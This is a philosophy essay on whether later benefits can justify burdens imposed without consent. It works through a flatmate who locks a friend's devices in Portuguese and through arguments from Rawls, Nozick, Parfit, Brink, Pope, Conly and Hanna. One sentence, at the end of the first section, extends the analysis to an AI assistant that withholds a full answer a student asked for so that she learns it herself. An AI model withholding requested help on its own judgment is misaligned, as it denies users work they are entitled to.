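# Whether Later Benefits Can Justify Burdens Imposed Earlier in a Life Without Consent

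## The question and what is needed to judge it

A person who goes to the dentist accepts an unpleasant hour now to avoid worse pain later. Most people think this is sensible, and few think it is anyone's business but hers. Things are less simple when someone else makes the choice. Governments make workers pay into pensions, and a university department may make its students take logic, whether or not they want to and partly for their own later good. The question here is when, if ever, a later benefit to a person can justify a burden that someone else imposed on her earlier without her consent.

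A burden here is any loss, pain, effort or restriction that falls on a person during part of her life. It is imposed when someone else brings it about without her valid consent at the time. A life stage is a stretch of one person's life, of any length, considered as the bearer of burdens or benefits, such as the years of a degree or the decades after it. Talk of stages need not imply that a person is made up of smaller people. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, uses similar language while staying neutral on whether persons themselves have parts in time or only have lives that do.

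### The language case

Ana is a competent adult who speaks no Portuguese and does not want to learn it. She uses her own language at work, with friends and around her city, and she would rather spend her evenings on other things. Her flatmate thinks she is making a mistake and has told her why. She listened and said no. One night he switches her phone, laptop and television to Portuguese and locks the setting with a password, which he withholds from her for a year.

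Ana has a bad year. She misreads messages, spends an hour on forms that used to take ten minutes, gives up on films and feels stupid in her own home. She asks for the password many times. By the end of the year she reads Portuguese easily, and over the following decades the language brings her friendships and work she would otherwise never have had. Her life goes much better than it would have without the locked year. The flatmate had good reason to expect roughly this result, gained nothing himself and acted only for her sake.

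The story is artificial, since a real Ana would buy another phone, but it is useful because it settles the facts. In most real disputes over an imposed burden, the two sides disagree about whether the benefit will ever arrive. Here Ana received it, so any remaining objection must rest on something else.

The flatmate acted paternalistically. He meets all three conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* offers: one person's act or omission interferes with another's liberty or autonomy; he does it without her consent; and he does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare, or in some other way promote her interests, values or good. Because omissions count, a doctor who keeps a diagnosis from a patient for her own good can also act paternalistically. The definition leaves open whether paternalism is wrong, so calling the flatmate paternalistic does not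 show that he acted wrongly.

Some modest defences of paternalism do not cover Ana's case. A soft paternalist, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, allows interference only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge and nobody present can warn him in a language he understands, so they may hold him back until they find out whether he knows about the damage. But the flatmate did warn Ana, and she understood him. A weak paternalist will also override people's choice of means when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. Portuguese was never one of Ana's ends, nor a means to any of them, unless "a good life" counts as an end so broad that every choice she makes is a means to it. Anyone defending the flatmate therefore has to make the fairly strong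 claim that it is sometimes right to overrule an informed adult about what is worth having.

### What "compensates" can mean

The defender will probably say that the later benefit compensates Ana for the bad year. That one word can carry three separate claims.

Saying that a benefit justifies a burden may mean only that the benefit outweighs the burden. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this factual outweighing, and says that it holds most clearly where everyone would choose to have both the burden and the benefit rather than neither. This claim compares the sizes of the benefit and the burden, regardless of who receives each.

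It may also mean that the person who bore the burden receives the benefit, and that the benefit makes up for what she bore. This is compensation in the strict sense, and it depends on personal identity. If Ana's miserable year had taught Portuguese to a stranger instead of to her, the benefit might have been just as large, but it would not have compensated Ana. Parfit allows one exception, for benefits to people we love.

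Or it may mean that the benefit justifies the imposition, in the sense that the flatmate was permitted to do what he did. This does not follow from the first two claims. Twenty years later, Ana can tell him, without contradicting herself, that her life is far better for that year, that she is the one who benefited, and that he had no right to do it. Similarly, a neighbour who takes a bicycle without asking and returns it a week later with new brakes has left the owner better off, but still had no right to take it.

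Parfit complains that other writers conflate these ideas. He quotes Rawls's phrase "cannot be justified by, or compensated for by" as an example of combining two different thoughts. He is interested in burdens and benefits that fall to different people. He grants that a stranger's gain never compensates me for my loss. But someone may still hold that the gain morally outweighs the loss, meaning roughly that we ought to bring about the gain even if it requires the loss. The loss would then be justified without being compensated. Ana, by contrast, has been compensated but disputes that her burden was justified.

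The flatmate can reply that Ana's complaint may be about the size of her gain after all. If a person's good includes making her own decisions, or having others respect her as an independent agent, then being overruled was itself a loss, and she gained less than it seemed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on such a view of the good, whether paternalism leaves someone better off is no longer a purely factual question. The reply is right that this loss should be counted. But if being overruled is just one more loss to be weighed, a good enough later life outweighs it, and Ana's complaint should fade as her benefits grow. She can reject that conclusion by granting that the benefits outweighed all her losses, including the insult, while maintaining that the decision was hers to make.

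### Where the question comes from

The problem is a by-product of a debate about utilitarianism, the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total of benefits minus burdens, whoever receives them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls reconstructs how someone might come to hold this view. Each of us may balance our own losses against our own gains, and "impose a sacrifice on ourselves now" for a greater advantage later. By the same reasoning, a society may accept losses to some of its members for larger gains to others. Rawls answers that this extension works only by conflating many people into one, and he concludes that utilitarianism fails to take seriously the distinction between persons.

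Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, made much the same complaint in 1974. People go to the dentist, diet, and save for their old age, each time accepting a burden for a greater overall good. But society consists only of individual people, and is not a larger being that makes sacrifices for its own later benefit. When some people are burdened for the sake of others, the benefit goes to someone other than the person who made the sacrifice.

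Both arguments require that trading a loss now for a later gain be acceptable within one life, because they contrast this with trading one person's loss for another person's gain. According to Brink, the difference is that compensation is "automatic" within a life, since the person who makes the sacrifice also receives the benefit. He uses this point to defend temporal neutrality, the principle that the timing of a benefit or burden within a life has no importance in itself. He also observes that Rawls, Nozick and others accept balancing within a life at least for the sake of argument. They objected to balancing across lives and had little reason to examine balancing within one.

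In that other half, the person who weighs the burdens against the benefits is always the person whose life it is. Rawls's individual imposes the sacrifice on himself, and Nozick's dieters and savers choose theirs. In a sentence Brink quotes, Nozick objects to others sacrificing a person for the social good because the victim gets no "overbalancing good" and because "no one is entitled to force this upon him". Ana does get an overbalancing good, so the first objection doesn't apply to her. The second remains unanswered, because people's freedom to accept a burden for their own benefit doesn't settle what others may do to someone who refuses. Nozick recognized this, writing that his argument yields a ban on sacrificing one person to benefit another, and that it would take further steps to reach a ban on using force against a person for her own benefit.

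The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* finds a related gap in his case against utilitarianism. Nozick claims that gains to some people do not balance losses to others, then concludes that whoever imposes such losses wrongs the losers, without noting that this is a further claim. A defender of the flatmate who relies on Rawls and Nozick takes the same kind of step in the opposite direction, from "Ana's gains balance her losses" to "he may impose the losses", and also needs an argument for it.

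Balancing within a life can be acceptable even when the person doesn't do it herself. Parfit gives the example of doctors treating an unconscious patient, who rightly choose the operation that will give her the smallest total of suffering, even if all of that suffering then falls within one period. The patient has chosen nothing, yet hardly anyone thinks the doctors are unfair to her during that period. In another of his cases, the Child's Burden, we must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child that will bring a greater benefit either to the same child in adult life or to someone else, such as his younger brother. Most people think it matters who benefits. If it is the child himself, there is at least no unfairness, and that helps to justify the hardship. Parfit says that even people who reject all trading of one person's losses for another's gains think that one can be justified in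 burdening a child for his own greater good later.

These cases show that an outsider may sometimes do the balancing, but it is harder to apply them to Ana. The unconscious patient has no present will for the doctors to consult, and a young child's refusal does not carry the authority of an adult's. Ana was awake, informed and of age, and she said no. Mill drew the line in about the same place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he put the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism when it concerns a child, and on the paternalist when it concerns an adult of sound mind. Anyone defending the burden imposed on Ana therefore has to cite something besides the size of her benefit or explain why its size is enough.

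### Three accounts of what justifies the burden

Philosophers' answers fall roughly under three accounts.

On the balancing account, someone may impose a burden on a person when he can expect it to make her life as a whole sufficiently better. Her refusal may be evidence of how heavy the burden will be, or may make it heavier, but does not by itself make it wrong to impose the burden.

On the consent account, a later benefit justifies an imposed burden only with the person's agreement, in some recognised form. Since she did not agree when the burden was imposed, defenders of this account have to say whether it is enough that she agreed earlier, agreed later, or would have agreed.

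Under ex ante contractualism, an act is permissible if one can justify it to each person by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Good or bad luck afterward therefore doesn't change whether it was permissible to impose a burden on her.

On the balancing account, the doctor's reasoning is the general rule. The flatmate therefore did nothing wrong if the expected gain was large enough, and in the story it was large.

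The consent account often rests on the idea that people own their lives. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a life belongs to the person living it, and that she must therefore be the one to decide, for better or worse. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, for the criminal law, he took this to mean that a benefit someone would not voluntarily seek is never a good reason for a prohibition. Ana could make the same argument to the flatmate, even though he is not making law. Kantians reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they object that overruling a competent adult treats her merely as a means to her own good.

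Ex ante contractualism arose from the debate over the separateness of persons. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, traces it to T. M. Scanlon's proposal that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that no one could reasonably reject. For risky acts, contractualists disagree about whether people's complaints should depend on their prospects beforehand (ex ante) or on how things turn out (ex post). *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, which argues against the ex ante view, says it requires us to satisfy the strongest individual claim, measured by the expected value a policy gives each person in advance. The theory mainly addresses conflicts between several people, but Ana's case involves only her own burdens and benefits, and her prospects favoured the lock. If only prospects count, the ex ante view gives the same answer as the balancing account here. It can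 differ only if she could reasonably object on the ground that she refused.

So people who accept different accounts can disagree about Ana even if they agree on every fact about what she lost and gained. Judging her case, or one like it, requires the following checks. The first compares the size of the benefit with the size of the burden, because if the benefit is smaller, there is no net gain to appeal to.

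1. Does the later benefit outweigh the burden?
2. Is the person who pays the person repaid? A year changes Ana little, but over longer stretches the memories and intentions that connect a person to her later self may thin out.
3. Does the benefit prevent a harm, or does it only add a good?
4. Did she agree beforehand, or would she have agreed?
5. If she approves afterwards, does that count?
6. Could the burden have been justified to her in advance?

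The same checks apply when an AI assistant withholds the full answer a student wants tonight so that she can solve the problem herself next month.

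## Whether the later benefit outweighs the burden

On the balancing account, the flatmate's defence is that he could reasonably expect the locked year to make Ana's life as a whole sufficiently better. People already apply most of the reasoning behind this defence to their own lives, so it deserves to be laid out properly before anyone rejects it as a thin excuse.

### Why later years count as much as this one

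Temporal neutrality is the natural starting point. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Brink quotes, wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." If someone skips the dentist only because the drilling is today and the toothache is next year, she is making a mistake. Sidgwick thought a person's good consists in pleasure, but he noted that the principle works equally well with other views of the good. A defender of the flatmate can therefore count Ana's friendships and work as benefits in their own right.

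Temporal neutrality forbids caring less about a benefit because it comes later, but it allows caring less for other reasons that often accompany lateness. Distant benefits are usually less certain, since Ana might die young or move somewhere her Portuguese is useless, and it makes sense to discount them for that uncertainty. She might also be able to do more with a language at thirty than at seventy, which would be a reason to favour her thirties. Brink treats both adjustments as applications of temporal neutrality because they depend on the benefit's size or likelihood rather than its date.

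Brink also allows that the shape of a life may matter. Some philosophers, among them J. David Velleman in 1991, think a life can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. On one such view, a life that moves from failure and pain to success is better than one with the same contents in reverse. Brink doesn't defend this view, but he thinks it is coherent and that a temporally neutral person could accept it if the order really adds value to the whole. This helps the flatmate a little, since Ana's bad year came before the good decades, but it helps him less if improvement is valuable only when the person has brought it about herself.

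Neutrality asks people to make sacrifices, so it needs some justification to offer them. Brink's is the automatic compensation within a life that Rawls's and Nozick's arguments also relied on. A sceptic might answer that Ana-this-year and Ana-in-ten-years are different parts of her, and that one part is not repaid by what another part receives. Brink replies that parts are the wrong candidates for compensation. A momentary slice of a person doesn't last long enough to be paid back. Longer stretches overlap, so that a single evening of the locked year belongs to Ana's twenties, to her time in the flat and to any number of other stretches, and nothing determines which of them is owed. The whole person is the obvious creditor, and it usually takes a whole person to carry out the projects that people care about. (Parfit, who thinks it can be rational to care less about a future to which one is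 less closely connected, would let Ana mark her gain down.)

So far this concerns only what Ana has reason to do. Brink also quotes a passage from Adam Smith that seems to bring in outsiders. Smith's "impartial spectator" sees another person's present and future at nearly the same distance, because he does not feel "worn out by the present labour" of the person he watches. The flatmate is in roughly that position. He isn't the one who wants a quiet evening, so that desire does not distort his view of the next thirty years. This is probably the best reason for letting someone else weigh the benefit against the burden. But an observer who doesn't feel the labour is also badly placed to judge how heavy it is. Smith's spectator also only applauds a prudent man's self-command, and does not take over when someone lacks it.

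### The sum

A balancer who does not know how things will turn out has to work with expectations. In the simplest form:

expected net value = (probability of the gain × size of the gain) − burden

Suppose that the locked year costs Ana 10 units, that knowing Portuguese would be worth 25 to her, and that the flatmate puts the chance of success at 0.6. The units are arbitrary, and only the proportions matter. The expected gain is 0.6 × 25 = 15, and taking away the burden leaves +5. The lock breaks even when the probability times 25 equals 10, which is at 0.4. (Seana Shiffrin would object to the subtraction itself, because she denies that harms and pure benefits trade off so simply.)

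The full burden is subtracted because Ana has the bad year whether or not she ends up knowing Portuguese. The +5 is an average of two outcomes, a 0.6 probability that she ends up 15 ahead and a 0.4 probability that she ends up 10 behind. The break-even probability is the burden divided by the gain, so it falls as the imagined gain rises. Anyone who places a high enough value on what they think is good for other people can therefore pass this test on very slim odds. If the flatmate persuades himself that Portuguese is worth 100, for example, a one in ten chance is enough to break even.

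Small errors are enough to reverse the result. If the true chance of success is 0.3, the net value is 7.5 − 10 = −2.5. There is some reason to expect errors in this direction. Among people with opinions about their friends' lives, those who go as far as locking a friend's phone are the ones with the highest estimates, and some of those estimates are high by mistake. The flatmate can easily misjudge the burden too, since he doesn't have to fill in the forms. If the year's burden on Ana is 16 instead of 10, the result is −1 even with his original odds.

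He also has to count only the gain that the lock produces. Suppose Ana had a 0.2 chance of learning Portuguese without the lock, perhaps because a job in Lisbon would have changed her mind. The lock then raises her chance from 0.2 to 0.6, which is worth 10, and the burden cancels that gain exactly.

Finally, the lock has to be compared with alternatives other than doing nothing. The flatmate could have left Ana's devices alone and kept offering to pay for lessons. Suppose this would have caused Ana 2 units of annoyance and had a 0.3 chance of success. Its net value would be 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, slightly higher than the lock's, although it is only half as likely to work. On the balancing account, the lock would then be the wrong choice even though its net value is positive.

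Those who weigh benefits against burdens disagree about how strongly to prefer the gentler option. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, argues for laws that force people to do what is good for them, and she would choose whichever measure has the greatest margin of benefits over costs. She thinks this will sometimes be the coercive one, since people may prefer a ban to endless hectoring. She contrasts her view with that of the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who once held that if a society can achieve its end without restricting liberty, it must do so even at great expense or inconvenience. Conly instead counts a restriction on liberty as one cost among others, with no special priority.

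### Benefits she never endorses

So far we have assumed the figure of 25. Suppose 15 of it comes from friendships and work that Ana grows to love, and the other 10 from Portuguese literature. The flatmate believes that great novels enrich any life, but Ana reads several and finds them boring for the rest of her life. The net value is still +5 if the novels count as a benefit, but 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1 if they don't.

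The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would leave out benefits that the person herself does not value. Sládeček (2021) reports in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* that Dworkin held that nothing can make a person's life go better for her if she thinks it worthless. This is the endorsement constraint. Will Kymlicka, another liberal philosopher, similarly argues that a life goes better only if the person leads it from the inside, by her own beliefs about value. If they are right, imposing a good on someone who sees no value in it is self-defeating, because she bears the burden and gets no benefit. The constraint concerns how much Ana gains, not what others may do to her, so a balancer could accept it without changing anything else in his view.

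How much the endorsement requirement excludes depends on how one reads it. Thomas Hurka, who thinks that mild coercion can improve people's lives, distinguishes two versions. On the strong version, an activity has no value unless the person endorses it; on the weak version, endorsement only adds to its value. He finds the strong version absurd. Sládeček illustrates the point with Kafka, whose low opinion of his own writing did not make it worthless. The example isn't quite fair to Dworkin, who was talking about what makes a life better for the person living it; a novel can be a masterpiece without having done its author any good. But the weak version gives Dworkin much less than he needs. If unendorsed novels are worth 4 to Ana instead of 10, her total gain is 19 and the sum is 0.6 × 19 − 10 = +1.4, so the lock passes again.

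Even the strong version has a gap because, as Richard Arneson points out, coercion can produce endorsement. If the locked year turns Ana into someone who loves Portuguese novels, she endorses them and the constraint is satisfied. Dworkin grants that some paternalism can be acceptable when the person comes to endorse it, but he limits which endorsements count. *Liberalism and Paternalism*, a critique of Dworkin, calls these limits arbitrary and argues that he overlooks how far the law shapes people's convictions anyway. The criticism has some force, but Dworkin seems to need some limits. Without them, a pill that made Ana delighted with whatever had happened to her would turn any imposition into a benefit.

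Discussing changing ideals, Brink observes that who one becomes depends partly on what one does now, though philosophers often describe such cases as if a person's later values were already fixed and her earlier self had to decide whether to respect them. Without the lock, there would probably never have been a later Ana who cared about Portuguese. So when she refused to learn it, she was not neglecting a future self's interests, and the flatmate can't claim that he was defending them. He can still say that the Portuguese-speaking life contains more good.

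The political philosopher T. M. Wilkinson rejects the constraint for three reasons. First, he argues that when people make certain important mistakes about their lives, the constraint is either implausible or too narrow to exclude as much paternalism as Dworkin wants. If someone sincerely believes that her friendships are worthless, it is hard to believe that they therefore do her no good. But if Dworkin makes an exception for her, the constraint no longer rules out paternalism intended to save her friendships. Second, Wilkinson argues that no reading of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds. If Ana despises her Portuguese at thirty, treasures it at fifty and despises it again at seventy, it is unclear which of her judgments determines what the language was worth. Third, he denies that the value of integrity, on which Dworkin's main argument rests, supports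 Dworkin's opposition to paternalism.

None of this commits Wilkinson to defending the flatmate, since one can think that unwanted goods sometimes benefit people and still oppose forcing those goods on them. In their review of his 2025 book, *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism*, Kenner and Story (2026) describe him as largely critical of paternalistic health policies, especially those that remove unhealthy options or make them costlier.

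The objections to the strong version look right. The weak version is more plausible, and it should make an outsider wary of large gains made up of things the person has never wanted. But in the original story Ana does value what the language brought her, so the flatmate can still claim that the benefit outweighs the burden. He still lacks a reason to think that this gave him permission.

### From "better for her" to "may be imposed on her"

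Opponents of paternalism sometimes say that autonomy always takes priority when it conflicts with a person's good. Feinberg said so in 1986, and compared sovereignty over one's own life to virginity, which even a minor invasion destroys. *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope 2002) describes how he changed his view two years later, accepting that a person's own good always gives some reason to interfere, though rarely if ever a weighty enough one. Feinberg then has to decide when that reason is weighty enough, as does anyone who weighs autonomy against a person's good.

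Pope tries to say exactly when. By hard paternalism he means restricting someone's substantially autonomous choices for her own good, and he argues that it is justified if and only if it meets seven conditions:

1. There is strong evidence that the case meets the other six conditions.
2. The aim is to protect the person from significant harm.
3. She has little at stake in being free to do the thing, or she has a lot at stake but irrationally.
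4. No morally preferable, less restrictive alternative would achieve the aim.
5. The restriction is very likely to work.
6. The harm it prevents outweighs any harm it causes.
7. It restricts her no more than necessary.

Several of these are factors already used in weighing the benefit against the burden, but with a higher threshold. A chance of 0.6 is hardly "very likely", and Pope would want much better evidence than a flatmate's hunch. His premise is that beneficence can outweigh autonomy when the harm is great and the restriction trivial, and his standard example is the seat belt. The flatmate's case clearly fails this test, because not speaking Portuguese is no significant harm to a woman who lives her whole life in another language, and a year without a usable phone is not a trivial restriction.

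Seat-belt laws are a harder example than they seem because, as the public health law scholar Lawrence Gostin points out, such a law has only a very small chance of helping any given person. Pope answers that one should judge the law by its effect on everyone it governs. But that gives up the appeal of balancing within a life, since one driver's survival then helps to justify another driver's inconvenience. A better answer is to weigh the burden and benefit for each driver separately. Buckling up barely burdens a driver and gives her a small chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so the expected benefit can outweigh the burden for each of them.

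Pope's conditions also appear to justify banning cigarettes, though he acknowledges that most people at the time did not accept a ban. He keeps the conditions and asks people to revise their judgment. That is legitimate for a theory that gets most other cases right, but it means he cannot cite ordinary opinion to support the conditions on one of the largest questions they address.

The strongest objection to Pope is that outsiders don't know what is good for people. Pope retells Jeremy Bentham's story of a countryman with bad eyes who consults an oculist and finds him drinking wine. The oculist tells him to give up drinking. The countryman replies that the oculist hasn't, and that his eyes don't look good either. The oculist agrees, but says he loves his bottle more than his eyes. An outsider can see that drinking harms the oculist's eyes without knowing how much he values it.

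Pope replies that this is a generalization with exceptions. People are usually the best judges of their own interests, but evidence can show that they are not in a particular matter. The paternalist also need not impose outside values. Many smokers agree that smoking is a bad choice for them but lack the discipline to stop, so a ban would serve a good they already recognize. This is a fair answer for smokers who want to quit, but a much weaker one for the oculist, who has weighed his eyesight against drinking and sincerely stands by his choice.

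Conly builds her whole case on people who want to quit, or would if they were thinking clearly. Her premise is that people are bad at choosing means to their own ends, even when they are well informed, and that coercion is justified whenever it helps them reach those ends and its drawbacks are acceptable. She accepts no other test for when paternalism is permissible. New York's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants is one of her best examples. Among restaurants whose practice the city could determine, half used trans fats before a year-long voluntary campaign, and half still used them after it. The ban brought the share below 2 percent. Since nobody has a particular taste for trans fats, diners gave up almost nothing. She is more doubtful about New York's proposal to stop people buying soda with food stamps, because soda is cheap enough that they might pay cash.

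Conly would not defend the flatmate either, because Portuguese serves none of Ana's ends and Conly rejects paternalism that gives people new ones. She also wants governments to do the interfering, not individuals acting on their own initiative. Sládeček leans the other way on who should interfere. He might tolerate a room-mate who switched off the television to make him read philosophy, but not police who did the same. However, his example comes from a discussion of a philosopher who already believes that reading is the better way to spend his evening.

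The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues against Conly that paternalism is wrong mainly because it fails to respect people. In his view, people have the authority, within limits, to demand that others let them make their own choices, and the paternalist ignores that authority. Conly replies that judging someone's abilities accurately is not disrespectful. Everyone has the biases she describes, including lawmakers, so paternalists need not think themselves superior; they are only making the decision in better circumstances. She adds that the law already restricts people for the sake of others, and that restricting someone for her own sake should be easier to justify because she is the one who benefits.

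To support this, she borrows a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A tree has crushed an unconscious person, and only amputating a leg will save her. It is permissible to take her own leg, but not an unconscious bystander's, since the bystander would get nothing in return. The case shows why compensation matters. But Conly herself notes that for most people, Thomson included, a conscious patient's refusal would rule out the amputation, and Ana's position is like that of the conscious patient. The point about shared biases also misses Darwall's complaint. He objects to paternalists taking a decision that belongs to someone else, not to their low opinion of that person's judgment. A person's poor record at making a decision doesn't obviously entitle others to make it.

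Of these three defenders, only Jason Hanna seems prepared to say the flatmate did nothing wrong. In *In Our Best Interest* (2018), he holds that advancing some of a person's interests is always a valid reason to intervene, and that intervention is permissible when it serves her best interest overall and wrongs no third party. Cohen, in his review of the book, finds the argument immensely compelling on its own terms. Hanna tries to show that the usual complaints are not really about paternalism. If governments abuse paternalistic drug laws, that is an argument against abusive drug laws. If doubting that an adult will act prudently is insulting, then professors insult their students by requiring drafts before the final paper.

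Hanna also attacks the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Feinberg would not let the state require motorcyclists to wear helmets, but would let it require them to take a safety course before deciding whether to wear one. Hanna asks what justifies the course for a rider who doesn't want to take it. If it is justified because it is good for her, then paternalism is acceptable after all, and Feinberg can't reject that justification without also rejecting the course.

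Drawing on William Glod, Cohen thinks that someone can still resist if she does not want to fail but prefers the freedom to fail by her own decisions to a safer life in which others decide for her. Hanna's side can answer that this preference cannot have infinite weight, especially when a minor intervention would do her a lot of good, and that taking it seriously would endanger compulsory pension contributions, prescription rules and much safety regulation. Cohen accepts that risk, saying that perhaps those policies need some other justification, or perhaps liberals have been inconsistent. He also suggests that the answer about weight misunderstands her. She denies that others may treat a benefit to her as a reason to act without her consent, so she is not weighing her freedom against that benefit.

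If she is right, no improvement in the flatmate's figures could justify what he did. The drawback of her position is that it rules out not only the locked phone but also pensions and prescription rules wherever their only rationale is paternalistic. Hanna can allow all of these, but then he has to accept that Ana has no complaint.

### An outsider who makes no mistakes

A balancer might explain Ana's complaint as a reasonable fear of error. Mill argued that when society interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly", and the adjustments to the sum help explain why. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* finds two kinds of argument in Mill, one utilitarian and one that gives absolute value to free choice. The utilitarian kind, which includes this argument from odds, can establish only a presumption against interference, and that presumption gives way where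 the outsider really does know better.

We can test whether error is the whole problem by removing it. Donald Regan, in a passage that Pope quotes, imagines a paternalist who "does not make mistakes", to ask what would be justified in principle before worrying about practice. If the flatmate were like this, he would know that Ana will learn Portuguese and love what it brings, that the burden of the year will be exactly 10, and that nothing milder would work. The probability would be 1 and the net value +15. Ana could accept all these figures and still ask him why the decision was his to make.

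Conly denies that her view would lead to arranged marriages, partly because experts can't predict which couples will be happy and partly because people value the search for love as an end in itself. A perfect predictor would remove the first reason. The second doesn't apply to a man who hates dating but refuses the spouse the predictor has chosen. The only burden left to weigh is how much he would mind being forced to marry, and a happy enough marriage would outweigh that. Most people would still think it wrong to force him.

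The balancer's best reply is that nobody should trust intuitions about such cases. People formed those intuitions in a world where would-be paternalists are often wrong and sometimes self-serving, and their suspicion may persist even when a philosopher stipulates that the paternalist is right and well-meaning. A firm rule against overruling informed adults might also do more good than letting everyone act on their own calculations, even though it will occasionally forbid something beneficial. Both points carry weight, and together they might explain why the flatmate should have left the phone alone even if he was certain, since people who feel certain are often wrong.

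They are less convincing as an account of what Ana holds against him afterwards. By then the year is over, and she agrees that the figures came out well. If the rule mattered only because it prevents bad outcomes, he could tell her that breaking a useful rule did her good this time, and she would have no grievance of her own, only a general interest in people keeping to the rule. But she thinks that he wronged her in particular, because she had said no.

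## Whether the person who pays is the person repaid

The flatmate can point out that only Ana bore the burden of learning Portuguese. He can add that the woman who struggled with her phone at twenty-five is the same woman who has Portuguese friends at fifty-five, and that she gained more than she lost. Brink's case for treating the whole person as the one to be compensated supports him. But by fifty-five Ana may have forgotten most of the locked year and may care about different things. Parfit thinks that such changes can affect how much a later benefit should matter to the person who bears the burden now.

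### Connectedness

Parfit is a reductionist about personal identity. He thinks a person's survival over time consists only in certain physical and psychological continuities, with no soul or other "deep further fact" behind them. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he compares people to nations. The Norman Conquest weakened the continuity of England's people and political system. Once we know how much it weakened that continuity, there is nothing more to find out about whether the same nation survived.

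Connectedness consists of direct psychological ties, such as the tie between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Two times in a life can be linked by more or fewer of these ties. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of them. If Ana at eighty remembers nothing of the locked year, no direct tie of memory connects her to it, but continuity of memory remains if on every day in between she remembered the day before.

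In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that two relations, connectedness and continuity, give people reason to be specially concerned about their own futures. Since connectedness is usually weaker over long periods, he thinks a person can rationally care less about her distant future. This discount depends on connectedness rather than on time itself, so it hardly applies to next month and may not make much difference to next year, but it could be large over forty years.

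Parfit accepts the natural objection that every part of Ana's future is equally hers, but thinks this is too trivial to settle anything. His children and distant cousins are all equally his relatives, but that doesn't entitle the cousins to equal shares of his estate.

### What the deal is worth to Ana at the time

Let c stand for how closely Ana during the locked year is connected to Ana when the benefits arrive, where 1 is as closely as she is connected to herself tomorrow and 0 is no connection at all. Parfit gives no such scale, so the figures only illustrate his idea. The year costs Ana 10 units, and the expected gain is 15. If she cares about the gain in proportion to c, the deal is worth this much to her at the time:

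15c − 10

At c = 1 the result is +5, as before. It is zero at c = 2/3 and −2.5 at c = 0.5.

A single value of c is crude because the benefits arrive over decades. Suppose they come in three equal parts of 5, in her thirties, forties and fifties, with c at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The weighted gain is then 4.5 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 10.5, and the deal barely passes. If c is instead 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted gain is 9 and the deal fails.

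This matters to the flatmate because, as Parfit notes, the case for coercion is somewhat stronger if it stops someone from acting irrationally. If c is below 2/3 and Parfit is right, Ana can accept all the flatmate's figures and still rationally refuse, so the flatmate can't claim to be correcting a mistake in her reasoning.

But the formula measures only how much Ana may rationally care about her own future, not how much weight the flatmate should give it. Her friendships at fifty-five will be just as good for her then, however little she has in common with the Ana of the locked year. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient doesn't discount the back pain it will cause at seventy just because the patient will have changed a lot by then.

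The formula also favours the interests of whichever self applies it. If Ana at fifty-five applied the same discount to her past, with c at 0.5, the burden would shrink to 5 and the deal would be worth 15 − 5 = +10, compared with −2.5 from her earlier point of view. An outsider would need a further reason to adopt either point of view instead of the neutral +5.

### Is the discount justified?

Brink finds Parfit's conclusion oddly modest. If concern should track the relations that justify it, then weaker relations should make reduced concern appropriate, not merely permissible. Someone who saved for her old age as if it mattered as much as her youth would then be making a mistake. Brink himself thinks reductionism justifies neither a requirement nor a permission to reduce concern.

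Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, accepts that identity is not what matters, but denies that connectedness deserves much weight. He thinks Parfit conflates two ways connectedness might matter. People care whether they will keep their memories and character, which is partly why they dread Alzheimer's disease, but it doesn't follow that they should care less about themselves once they have it. If someone learns that she will develop Alzheimer's and then be tortured, Steuwer thinks she should be as horrified as if she were going to be tortured in good mental health. Similarly, parents may badly want their child to succeed, but they don't stop loving the child if he fails.

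The torture case is convincing about pain, but it less clearly carries over to goods. A woman might dread being tortured after she develops dementia and still see little reason to give up holidays now so that her nursing home will have a better library. But that may be only because the library would do her less good by then, not because she is weakly connected to her later self.

Steuwer's other main example is closer to Ana's case. A young woman from a working-class family is deciding whether to go to university and can foresee that it will change her a great deal. If connectedness deserves much weight, then the more university would change her, the more she should discount its benefits, because the graduate will be less like her. Parfit could answer that he only permits this discount, so he need not advise her to stay at home. Even so, it would be strange if the likelihood of learning a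 lot gave her a reason to care less about the result.

The philosopher David Shoemaker replies that people who improve themselves keep an important connection to their earlier selves, because the improved person carries out the earlier person's intention to improve. This reply works for deliberate self-improvement. But Steuwer points out that someone may become a parent for unrelated reasons while foreseeing that parenthood will make her more responsible. She doesn't intend the improvement, yet it seems no less worth having. Ana didn't intend to learn Portuguese either, so Shoemaker's reply would not help the flatmate.

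Steuwer concludes that continuity should get most of the weight. He treats continuity as all-or-nothing, and in ordinary human lives it lasts as long as the person does, so the whole life remains the unit of concern. This seems right for the kind of changes education brings. It is harder to accept in advanced dementia, where continuity may depend on very little.

### Protecting the later self from the earlier one

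Parfit's view has mostly helped Ana so far, but he also draws a conclusion from it that helps paternalists. If it can be rational to care less about one's distant future, then some very imprudent acts are no longer irrational. Something else must be wrong with them, and Parfit proposes that they are morally wrong.

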